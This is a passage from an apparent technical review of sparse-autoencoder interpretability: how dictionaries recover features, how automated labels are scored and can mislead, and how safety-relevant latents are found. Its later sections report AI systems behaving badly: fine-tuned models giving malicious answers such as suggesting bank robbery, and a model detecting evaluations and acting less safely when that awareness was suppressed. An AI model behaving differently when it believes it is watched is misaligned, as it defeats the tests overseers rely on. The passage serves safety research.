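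Their main result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atomic feature. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents that comes close to the lowest possible error will recover feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. Larger dictionaries should therefore find more and more of the same features, starting with the most common, much as the frequency rule for Sonnet suggests. Merging features is a poor strategy under these assumptions. A single latent for "tree beside a pavement" saves space until the dictionary has to describe a tree somewhere else.

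The theory also covers general features that are always active when a more specific one is. The absorption calculation doesn't apply there because the theory makes different assumptions. The dictionary may use as many latents as there are active features, so merging two latents saves nothing. The strengths of the general and specific features can also vary separately, whereas both were always 1 in the "short" example, and one merged latent can't reproduce both. Whether absorption is inevitable therefore depends partly on whether strengths vary independently in real models, which may differ between spelling and deception.

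The guarantee is weak. If the nth most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/n², the number of features guaranteed grows only as the square root of the number of latents, so a dictionary with 100 times as many latents is guaranteed only about ten times as many features. If frequencies follow Zipf's law and fall as 1/n, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, and Peng and colleagues think better proofs are possible.

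### Three predictions on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors that two large models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, produced for 90 million texts.

One prediction is that many features in a small dictionary will persist in every larger one. The researchers compared dictionaries of 4,096 latents with the five larger sizes, using Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7. About 73% of the directions for the Gemini model had a match in all five, as did 69% for the Nemotron model. When the researchers matched latents by the texts they fired on, rather than by direction, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

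Comparing the texts on which latents fire gives better evidence against tiling than comparing their directions. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, two directions can be up to 45 degrees apart and still match, so each latent in a coarse tiling of a circle would have a match in any finer one. Activity is harder to match, because a latent that fires on only a quarter of another's texts has a correlation of about 0.5 with it. Tiling can't easily explain why 60% or more of the latents have a match this close in activity in a dictionary 32 times the size. But the test shows only that the entries of a small dictionary persist, not that the many extra entries in the largest dictionary are also real units.

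If the entries are the right units, dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the features common to both. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across five sets of texts, some of which did not overlap. With principal component analysis, at most 15% matched, and usually close to zero. This makes it unlikely that the shared directions merely reflect similar data. But 41% to 74% of directions did not match, so a catalogue would still depend heavily on its training text.

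The most surprising prediction is that general features lost to splitting should return in still larger dictionaries. The researchers tested three hierarchies with known labels, covering places, biological species and the first letters of words. At every level, the average performance of each category's best single latent peaked in one of the two largest dictionaries. The table shows how often the Gemini model's latent for words starting with "a" fired on four groups of those words.

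| Latents in the dictionary | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this by proposing that the latents of small dictionaries are "molecules", mixtures of several atomic features. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. With one latent, a dictionary learns a mixture that fires for any pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for pets in general. With three, it can have one for each feature. By this account, the eleven San Francisco latents in Sonnet's largest dictionary are mixtures that share a general San Francisco component. A dictionary with enough latents, and enough of them active at once, would have a single latent for the city and separate ones for its parts.

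Size may not be the main reason for the recovery in the table. The dictionary of 2,048 latents had 32 active at a time, while the largest had 128. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries have 128 active too, the dip disappeared. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that many dictionaries are too sparse, but it is weaker evidence that splitting reverses as a dictionary grows. The breakdown of latents into molecules is also slightly circular, because the researchers used the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the atomic features.

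The theory can also explain manifolds. Features active in overlapping ranges can produce a curve in activation space even if their directions are unrelated. Peng and colleagues found small sets of latents that reproduced such curves for dates and colours. A circle in the activations therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks separate features.

The main limit on all this evidence is that neither model generates text. An embedding model has to summarise what a text is about, while a generative model's residual stream also contains grammar, plans for the next words and intermediate results. Features that matter for deception are more likely to be in this additional content. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

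### A test on a generative model

The two views predict different results as the dictionary grows, so researchers could decide between them by training dictionaries of different sizes, from about 16,000 latents to several million, on one layer of an open generative model, with several random seeds for each size. They would have to keep L0 the same across sizes, at around 200 and again at a higher value, so that they don't mistake an effect of sparsity for an effect of size.

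| Measurement | If the model has atomic features | If the dictionary tiles a continuous space |
|---|---|---|
| Share of S-words on which the "starts with S" latent fires | rises to nearly 100% | stays low or keeps falling |
| Share of latents above a fixed frequency that recur with other seeds | rises to nearly 100% | stays about the same |
| Number of latents for one quantity, such as hue | levels off | keeps rising |

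The comparison across seeds would be most informative if it included only latents that fire at least, say, once in 100,000 tokens. Paulo and Belrose measured the share of all latents that recur. That share could drop as dictionaries grow under either view, because larger dictionaries add rare latents that have had little training. A fixed frequency cutoff removes that effect. The threshold for a match should also be nearer to 0.95 than 0.7, so that merged latents don't count as pure ones.

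Results for existing dictionaries don't settle the question yet. Absorption was worse in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, but the atomic theory allows for a range of sizes in which general latents get worse before they recover. If general latents still hadn't recovered in dictionaries with several million latents and a high L0, that would be strong evidence against the theory for generative models. If they did recover, and the same latents appeared with every seed, we would have good reason to treat those latents as the model's own units, though only for features common enough for the dictionary to learn.

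## Labelling the entries and testing the labels

Each latent in a dictionary is only a direction and a record of when it fires until somebody works out what it represents, even if the latents match the model's own units. At one minute per latent, labelling the 16 million latents of the largest GPT-4 dictionary would take one person about 130 working years. Researchers therefore use automated interpretation, in which a language model writes and tests the labels. The labels often score well, but the usual tests are easier to pass than they look.

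### Writing a description

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version of this method for sparse autoencoders. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, highlighted the tokens on which it fired, and listed how strongly it fired on each. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, then wrote a short description of the pattern.

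The choice of passages affects both the description and its test score. Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 tokens. The 100 strongest cases all concern bank robberies, as do 40% of the others, and the rest concern other crimes. A model given only the strongest cases will write "bank robberies", which fits only 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 40% ≈ 41% of the tokens on which the latent fires. If the test also uses only the strongest cases, the description gets a perfect score. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied was a milder case, since Arabic script made up more of its strongest activity than of its activity overall.

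Sampling evenly from strong and weak activity has the opposite risk. Paulo and colleagues found that it sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be meaningful.

Some latents fire on few passages, which leaves few examples for labelling them. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30% fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, including 15% that never fired. When the researchers switched to text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired. So a latent can go unlabelled because the labelling text doesn't contain its concept.

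*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent pipeline. The researchers sorted documents into bins by how strongly a latent fired, with a separate bin for documents in which it didn't fire. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, ten documents from across the bins and had it write a description of up to 20 words. The model then used the description to guess the bins of 50 documents, and the score was the rank correlation between its guesses and the true bins. The researchers kept only latents that scored at least 0.7 and used them to detect AI-written text. In one version, this filter lowered the detector's F1 score only from 97.5 to 96.8. Removing badly described latents from a safety catalogue would leave gaps, even though a detector can work without them.

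Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing descriptions for a million latents at $200, or 0.02 cents each. The passages alone come to 1,280 tokens per latent, so the price would have to be at most 16 cents per million tokens.

Researchers may also be able to reuse labels. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary on four models together and attached a fifth by fitting a linear map from the existing latents to its activations. The existing labels then apply to the new model as well. But the shared latents left 59% of the variance in a Mistral model's activations unexplained, and 73% in a Qwen model's, so much of each new model still needed labels of its own. (Some newer methods skip the dictionary and have a model put an activation into words directly.)

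### Scoring a description

A second model, or a second call to the same one, then tests the description without access to the latent's activity. There are three common tests.

| Test | What the scoring model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the description and a passage | predict how strongly the latent fires on each token |
| Detection | the description and several passages | pick out the passages in which the latent fires |
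| Fuzzing | the description and passages with some tokens marked | judge whether the marked tokens fit the description |

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation and scored it by the correlation between predicted and true activity. Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing. They argue that a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so the most important thing a description can predict is whether the latent fires at all. Detection and fuzzing also take less compute, because the scoring model gives one short answer per passage instead of a number for every token.

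Detection and fuzzing work best together. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing, because the marked words match it, but score worse on detection.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even when the tests have the same name, because a threshold such as 0.7 means something different in each pipeline. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a version of simulation that predicts one number per text instead of one per token. It attributes most of the variance in scores to pipeline choices. Dugan and colleagues use the name "simulation score" for their correlation between bins.

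A latent with a low score may still be meaningful. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6, but when Paulo and colleagues increased its activity, the model produced words associated with reputation. Steering can thus support a label that describes the latent's effect on the output rather than the inputs that activate it.

### What a score of 92.5% can hide

Detection and fuzzing often use about as many passages where the latent fires as passages where it doesn't. Ordinary text is very different. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000. Its description correctly matches 90% of the tokens on which it fires, and wrongly matches 5% of the others. On a balanced test it scores (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5%. Over a billion tokens, the same description gives these results:

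| | Latent fires | Latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 9,000 | about 50 million |
| Description doesn't fit | 1,000 | about 950 million |

Specificity measures how often the described concept is present when the latent fires. Here it is 90%, because the description fits 9,000 of the 10,000 tokens on which the latent fires. Sensitivity measures how often the latent fires when the concept is present. Here it is 0.018%, because the latent fires on only 9,000 of the about 50 million tokens that seem to fit the description. Some of those matches would be mistakes by the scoring model rather than failures of the latent, but the score doesn't distinguish the two.

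When a latent like this one fires, the concept is probably present, but its failure to fire is almost no evidence that the concept is absent. Arguments based on a catalogue often depend on inferring absence in this way.

A small test can't rule this out. If a description makes no mistakes on n silent passages, its true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 50 passages, that is 6%. For even half of the matches in this example to be correct, the rate would have to be below 9,000 in a billion, or 0.0009%. Confirming that would take about 330,000 silent tokens without a mistake. At the price above, reading them would cost only about 5 cents per latent. It would be much harder to find a scoring model that makes fewer than one mistake in 100,000 judgements.

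Random passages where the latent is inactive are also too easy a test. The label "lying about finished work" clearly doesn't fit a cake recipe, so correctly predicting that the latent is inactive there doesn't show whether it distinguishes lies from honest mistakes. Passages that nearly fit the label are more informative.

### Measuring sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues checked specificity for several latents in Claude 3 Sonnet by having a stronger model rate how well the text around each activation matched the label. They found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, which is difficult to produce. A latent might also represent something narrower than its label, and would then not activate on text that matches the label perfectly. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent activated on the opening sentence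 of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Most concepts, especially abstract ones, lack such convenient test material.

Later researchers avoided part of this problem by starting from text on which the latent already fires. Following 2025 work by Tian and others, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the latent still fired when such text was paraphrased. In TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, rare latents still fired on 65% of paraphrases with 3,072 latents and k = 32, but on 58.5% with 12,288 latents and k = 128. Common latents stayed above 95%.

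Varying the two settings separately showed that k was responsible. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the average for rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, while quadrupling the number of latents hardly changed it. A larger k admits more latents that rank barely high enough to fire, and a small change in wording can push these below the cutoff. With k at 128, one latent ranked 128th, then fell to 155th after a paraphrase and stopped firing. Of the activations closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

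A higher k may separate features better but make rare latents less reliable, which complicates the advice of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who thought that many dictionaries have too few active latents. The loss of reliability also depends on the model. In a Qwen model with k = 128, rare latents still fired on 93% of paraphrases.

Huang and colleagues partly repaired the GPT-2 dictionary by adding a training penalty that applies when a competing latent overtakes an active one on the paraphrase. On new text, the penalty raised sensitivity for rare latents from 46.7% to 55.5% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, but it didn't help on Gemma 2 9B.

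In this study, a latent is "rare" if it fires on 0.5% to 5% of activations, so even the rarest latents tested were hundreds of times more common than the one in the base-rate example. The paraphrase test also misses some failures. For example, a deception latent might fire on poker bluffs but never on false reports of finished work, because a narrower latent has absorbed those cases. Paraphrasing the bluffs won't reveal this.

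### Passing the test without a description

The way researchers build a test can also give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for dictionaries and their labels. Most of the passages in which a latent fired were 17-token windows cut around its strongest activation, so the peak was usually on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, scored 0.979 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. The language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

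Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. If the marks in silent passages were in random positions instead, the rule's score would drop to 0.880, and its advantage would no longer be clear. But a second rule, which only counts the marks regardless of position, scored 0.969.

Because these shortcuts exist, a high score on such a test is weak evidence that the description is good, even if the language models didn't use them. In the few cases that could show whether they did, the models rarely followed the middle-token rule. OpenAI's original simulation benchmark has a similar flaw, because its files list the five passages with the strongest activity first. Predicting activity on those five and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

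Chen also built a fairer test by cutting passages at random places, so that position provided almost no information. Across 49 latents, a commercial scoring model reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions, compared with 0.013 when descriptions were swapped between latents. The descriptions therefore contain information about when latents fire, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variance in their activity.

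### Labels for an untrained model

A description can be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues found readable latents in a one-layer model with shuffled weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of check to several Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained TopK autoencoders on the resulting activations, and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder by fuzzing. In other versions of the test, they kept the trained word embeddings or used each model as it was before training.

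The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest. A control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector scored close to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. In the other random models, a word always enters as the same vector, so the activations still contain information about which word it was. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z contains their strengths. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the sparse strengths unchanged, so an autoencoder can still find the features. Transformers also have nonlinear steps, but the sparse structure survived those too in a small simulation by Heap and colleagues.

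Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity is spread over different words, and this showed a difference between trained and random models that the fuzzing scores had not. A latent that fires only on "span" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one word or a few. Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, and the control had high entropy without any meaningful features, but entropy and the fuzzing score together distinguish the cases. Heap and colleagues also note that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from untrained ones.

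A latent that fires on the word "deceive" and has the label "deception" would be a worrying entry in a safety catalogue. The label would score well, even though a random network could contain the same latent.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the dictionary random. One baseline freezes the decoder at its random starting values, so each latent writes a random direction. Another freezes the encoder in the same way, so each latent reads a random direction, though its threshold can still adjust. A third, called "soft-frozen", lets the decoder directions move during training but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

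For interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents per dictionary and tested each description on 50 passages where the latent fired and 50 where it didn't. With BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Other measures for the same dictionaries gave these results:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
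|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a concept with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, but that is based on the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline came close on every measure.

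The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of its length along a direction learned from the data. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature is far above chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but a latent may not need to be that close to be useful.

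A description predicts when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. The soft-frozen baseline trains its encoder freely, so the baseline with a frozen encoder is the fairer test of a label. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. That is still a lot for latents that read random directions, so a few convincing examples are weak evidence about a dictionary.

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at detecting concepts with a single latent in 21 of the 30, and at changing facts in 20. The fact-changing test was too insensitive in some settings to show much. In Llama, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485 on this test, compared with 0.527 for a trained one.

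Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries recover known features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and L0. When some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 features, nearly all among the most common, while explaining about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, and the other three recovered almost none.

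The test was demanding because the number of active features was 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7% for the active latents in the Gemma dictionaries. But the result agrees with Plascencia's, which also showed that a dictionary can reconstruct well without having found the features. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, since its frozen versions stayed competitive on real activations.

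The researchers present this as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and comparing their results on each measure.

### Before relying on a label

Wu and Che treat automatic labels as hypotheses and check them with new examples, matched prompts and interventions. For a latent labelled "false reports of finished work", the new examples should include both weak and strong activations, and enough ordinary text to estimate how often the label fits when the latent is inactive. The label should also do much better than a label taken from another latent, and better than any rule that doesn't use the label.

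Matched prompts can test specificity and sensitivity together. Researchers could write pairs of transcripts in which a model reports that all its tests passed, but ran them in only one of the two. If the latent fires on both, it probably responds to reports of test results. If it fires on neither, a narrower latent may be firing on these cases instead. The latent should also fire when the false report is worded differently, but not when the model is honestly mistaken. Researchers could also train another dictionary on a randomised copy of the model. If that dictionary has an equally good latent with the same label, the label probably describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

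These tests are practical for hundreds of latents but not millions, because someone has to write and check the transcripts. Researchers would have to choose which latents to test, and if they choose by searching the automatic labels, they will miss a deception latent labelled "formal status updates".

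## Finding the entries that matter for safety

The most obvious way to choose latents to test is to search their labels for words like "deception". Researchers can also contrast prompts with and without a concept, compare a model before and after training, or trace an output back to the latents that contributed to it. They have used each of these methods to find latents that change a model's behaviour, but each leaves most of the dictionary unexamined.

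### From a label to an effect

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained latents for backdoors in code, bias, lying, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous subjects such as making biological weapons. They warned readers not to conclude much from this, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Some latents fired on both a thing and discussion of it, such as code with security flaws and abstract discussion of those flaws. A latent for lying could similarly fire on text that only discusses lies.

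To find out what a latent does, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. Suppose latent i fires with strength fᵢ and has direction dᵢ. Ablation removes its contribution from the activation x, and steering adds a chosen amount α of its direction:

ablation: x − fᵢdᵢ  steering: x + αdᵢ

If ablating a latent associated with lying stops a model from giving a false answer, that answer depended on the latent. The latent may still matter if the answer stays the same, because another latent could carry the same information.

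Steering shows what a direction can do, even on inputs where the latent would never fire. If the model starts to lie when researchers add the lying direction, they have learned that the direction can make it lie, but not that it lies in ordinary use. To show that, they would need to find false statements the model made without steering and show that ablating the latent prevents them.

Researchers often suppress a latent by steering with a negative α. Where the latent is inactive, ablating it changes nothing, but steering still subtracts its direction and can produce an activation that the model would never compute itself. A strong enough push in almost any direction also makes the output incoherent. Good experiments therefore limit the steering strength and repeat the test with random latents.

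### Contrasting prompts

To search by contrast, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one concept and look for latents that fire on only one prompt of each pair. This method doesn't depend on labels.

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, used this method to build a catalogue specifically for safety. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and covered four subjects: pornography, politics, violence and terror. For each query about one of these subjects, a language model wrote a second version that left out the concept but kept the rest of the wording as similar as possible. This produced 10,000 pairs. The researchers then kept the latents that scored above a threshold on both of these measures:

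precision = C / (C + D)  recall = C / n

Here n is the number of pairs, C is the number of original queries on which the latent fires, and D is the number of rewritten queries on which it fires. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs about violence. A latent that fires on 300 original queries and 20 rewritten ones has a precision of 94% and a recall of 30%. A latent for one unusual method of attack might fire on five original queries and no rewritten ones. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 0.5%, so any recall threshold above that excludes it. Where absorption has occurred, the search therefore keeps the general latent and discards the narrow one that fires on queries the general one misses.

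The finished catalogue has labels and scores for 1,758 latents. To choose a sparsity setting, Weng and colleagues trained several TopK dictionaries of 20,480 latents on the MLP output of one middle layer:

| Active latents per token (k) | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 | 0.31 |
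| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | none |

The number of safety latents ranges from zero to 1,160 for the same layer of the same model, so none of these figures can be the number of safety features the model represents. The dictionary with the best reconstruction had no safety latents. The labels are also rough, since correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between predicted and real activity account for only about 9% to 14% of the variance.

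*Safe-SAIL* helps find latents that respond to harmful subjects, but a model can discuss terrorism without intending to help a terrorist. Its four subjects do not include the model misleading its own user, and pairs written to find such deception would cover only the kinds researchers had already thought of.

### Comparing a model before and after training

If a model starts to behave badly after further training, researchers can look for the latents that became more active, without having to guess the relevant concept.

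OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being trained to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

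The researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training data. They measured each latent's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

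The latent ranked tenth, which the researchers called "toxic persona", was the most effective. It fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and attempts to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced malicious answers in the misaligned models. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, with labels such as "sarcastic advice" and "scathing review". Someone searching the labels for "malice" or "deception" would probably have missed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned various characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the ones who would give such advice.

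The researchers chose the ten latents for their ability to misalign GPT-4o, so the latents' success at this is weak evidence on its own. Their ability to suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models is more convincing. The change in the toxic persona latent's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Some of the models it separated had been trained on subtly wrong advice and had not been used to rank the latents.

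This latent also became more active before the researchers' test detected misalignment. When they mixed correct and incorrect training examples, misalignment appeared on the test once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. But the latent's activity had already risen substantially when only 5% of the examples were incorrect and the models still scored zero. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same test but had become more deceptive according to other tests.

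The researchers steered with only 1,000 of the dictionary's 2.1 million latents, about 0.05%. Ranking latents by how much their activity increased also excludes those that became less active. In a follow-up study, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen the most and found several that could re-align the misaligned models when added back. Many of these caused only limited misalignment when subtracted from the original model, so testing latents only for whether they cause misalignment could miss them too.

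Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, another model could grade it, and the training was short and narrow. To see whether the method could work with less information, they repeated the ranking using only the training examples. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, so someone reading those 100 labels might have noticed them. But the researchers still needed prompts that elicited the bad behaviour to find out which latents affected it.

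### Tracing an output back to latents

A latent that becomes more active after training doesn't necessarily cause the new behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) therefore estimate which latents made a bad answer more likely. They use pairs of answers that one model gave to the same prompt, where only one answer in each pair shows the bad behaviour.

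The direct method would be to replace each latent's contribution with its average value and see how much less likely the answer becomes. With a dictionary of 2 million latents, that would take 2 million runs of the model for each token. Attribution approximates all of these results with one formula:

δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ)((a − ā)·dᵢ)

Here a is the activation on one token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and dᵢ is the latent's direction. The gradient g measures how a small change in the activation affects the model's loss on the answer. A large positive δᵢ means that the direction is unusually strong on this token and that removing it should make the answer less likely. The researchers need to compute g only once for all the latents. They average δᵢ over the prompt's tokens and subtract the corresponding score for the acceptable answer.

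Researchers compared ranking latents by attribution with ranking them by change in activity, using 35 pairs of answers and a model trained to give inaccurate health information. They took the top 100 latents by each measure, steered the model with each latent, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. More of the attribution latents affected misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true of a second model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Steering is a fairly independent check because the researchers computed attribution on existing answers and then generated new ones.

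The same latent ranked first in both cases. It fires on heated political argument, and the researchers called it "provocative". Steering with it also had the strongest effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Few people trying to find out why a model agrees too readily with its users would have checked latents for political commentary.

The approximation works badly when a latent has already made an answer nearly certain. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is how much stronger the latent's direction is than average. The formula then gives these estimates of how much the loss would rise if s went back to zero:

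| Strength above average (s) | Probability of the harmful answer | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.69 |

In this example, the latent's score falls as its true effect grows. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note this weakness and point to more accurate versions of attribution. Their formula also uses the activation's projection onto dᵢ instead of the latent's actual strength. Directions overlap in superposition, so an inactive latent can get a high score from other latents that are active.

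Attribution also needs examples of the behaviour. If a model deceives its users only in situations that nobody has sampled, researchers have no deceptive answer to trace.

### Latents for being tested

Anthropic uses sparse autoencoders in its pre-release audits of models and publishes the results in system cards. The main concern in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was that the model often detected when it was being tested. If it behaves well partly for that reason, the tests make it look safer than it is.

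The researchers trained a dictionary on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model saved partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model on several sets of prompts, including invented scenarios designed to elicit harmful behavior. On these scenarios, the ten latents whose activity increased most included "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". The same lists also included more mundane entries, such as one for colons after field names in a data format.

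To find out whether such latents affect behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Four were latents from the comparison, six were latents they had found less systematically, and four were differences in activations between contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". On 100 tempting scenarios, the unmodified model never took the harmful action, and over 80% of the time it said that it was being tested. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led it to take harmful actions, in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios. The rate for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, was about 11%.

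Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength produced no harmful actions, which suggests that the result isn't just damage from steering. But ten is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all latents could cause harmful actions, a random ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The effect also varied between tests. Harmful actions rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in those about financial crime.

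The "fake or suspicious content" latent makes the model more likely to produce words like "fraud" and "suspicious", so suppressing it may make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing inside the scenario as well as worse at noticing the test. Anthropic couldn't rule out that its directions mixed test awareness with ethics, but thought this less likely because the contrasting prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour and the latents' examples didn't seem to be about ethics.

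The researchers also checked whether the four latents from the comparison predicted behaviour without steering. They used 1,000 answers from the early snapshot, since the final model mentioned testing too often for a useful comparison. Among the answers that didn't mention testing, the latents' activity separated harmful answers from harmless ones only slightly better than chance. So these latents probably explain only a small part of why the model behaves well in some cases and badly in others, even though steering with them can change its behaviour.

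The same comparison found no latents related to deception or secrecy among those that changed during training. Anthropic called these experiments "far from airtight" and did not treat the result as ruling out deception. One reason for caution is that the ranking uses averages over tokens. A deception latent that fires at strength 10 on one token in a 2,000-token transcript adds only 0.005 to its average, so it would rank far below a formatting latent that becomes stronger by 0.1 on every token. A deception latent that was equally active in both snapshots wouldn't appear in the list.

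For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic still used sparse autoencoders, together with newer tools such as activation oracles and attribution graphs. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and attribution graphs map how features influence one another and the output. thezvi's blog commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a finding from the model's system card that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions from the operator.

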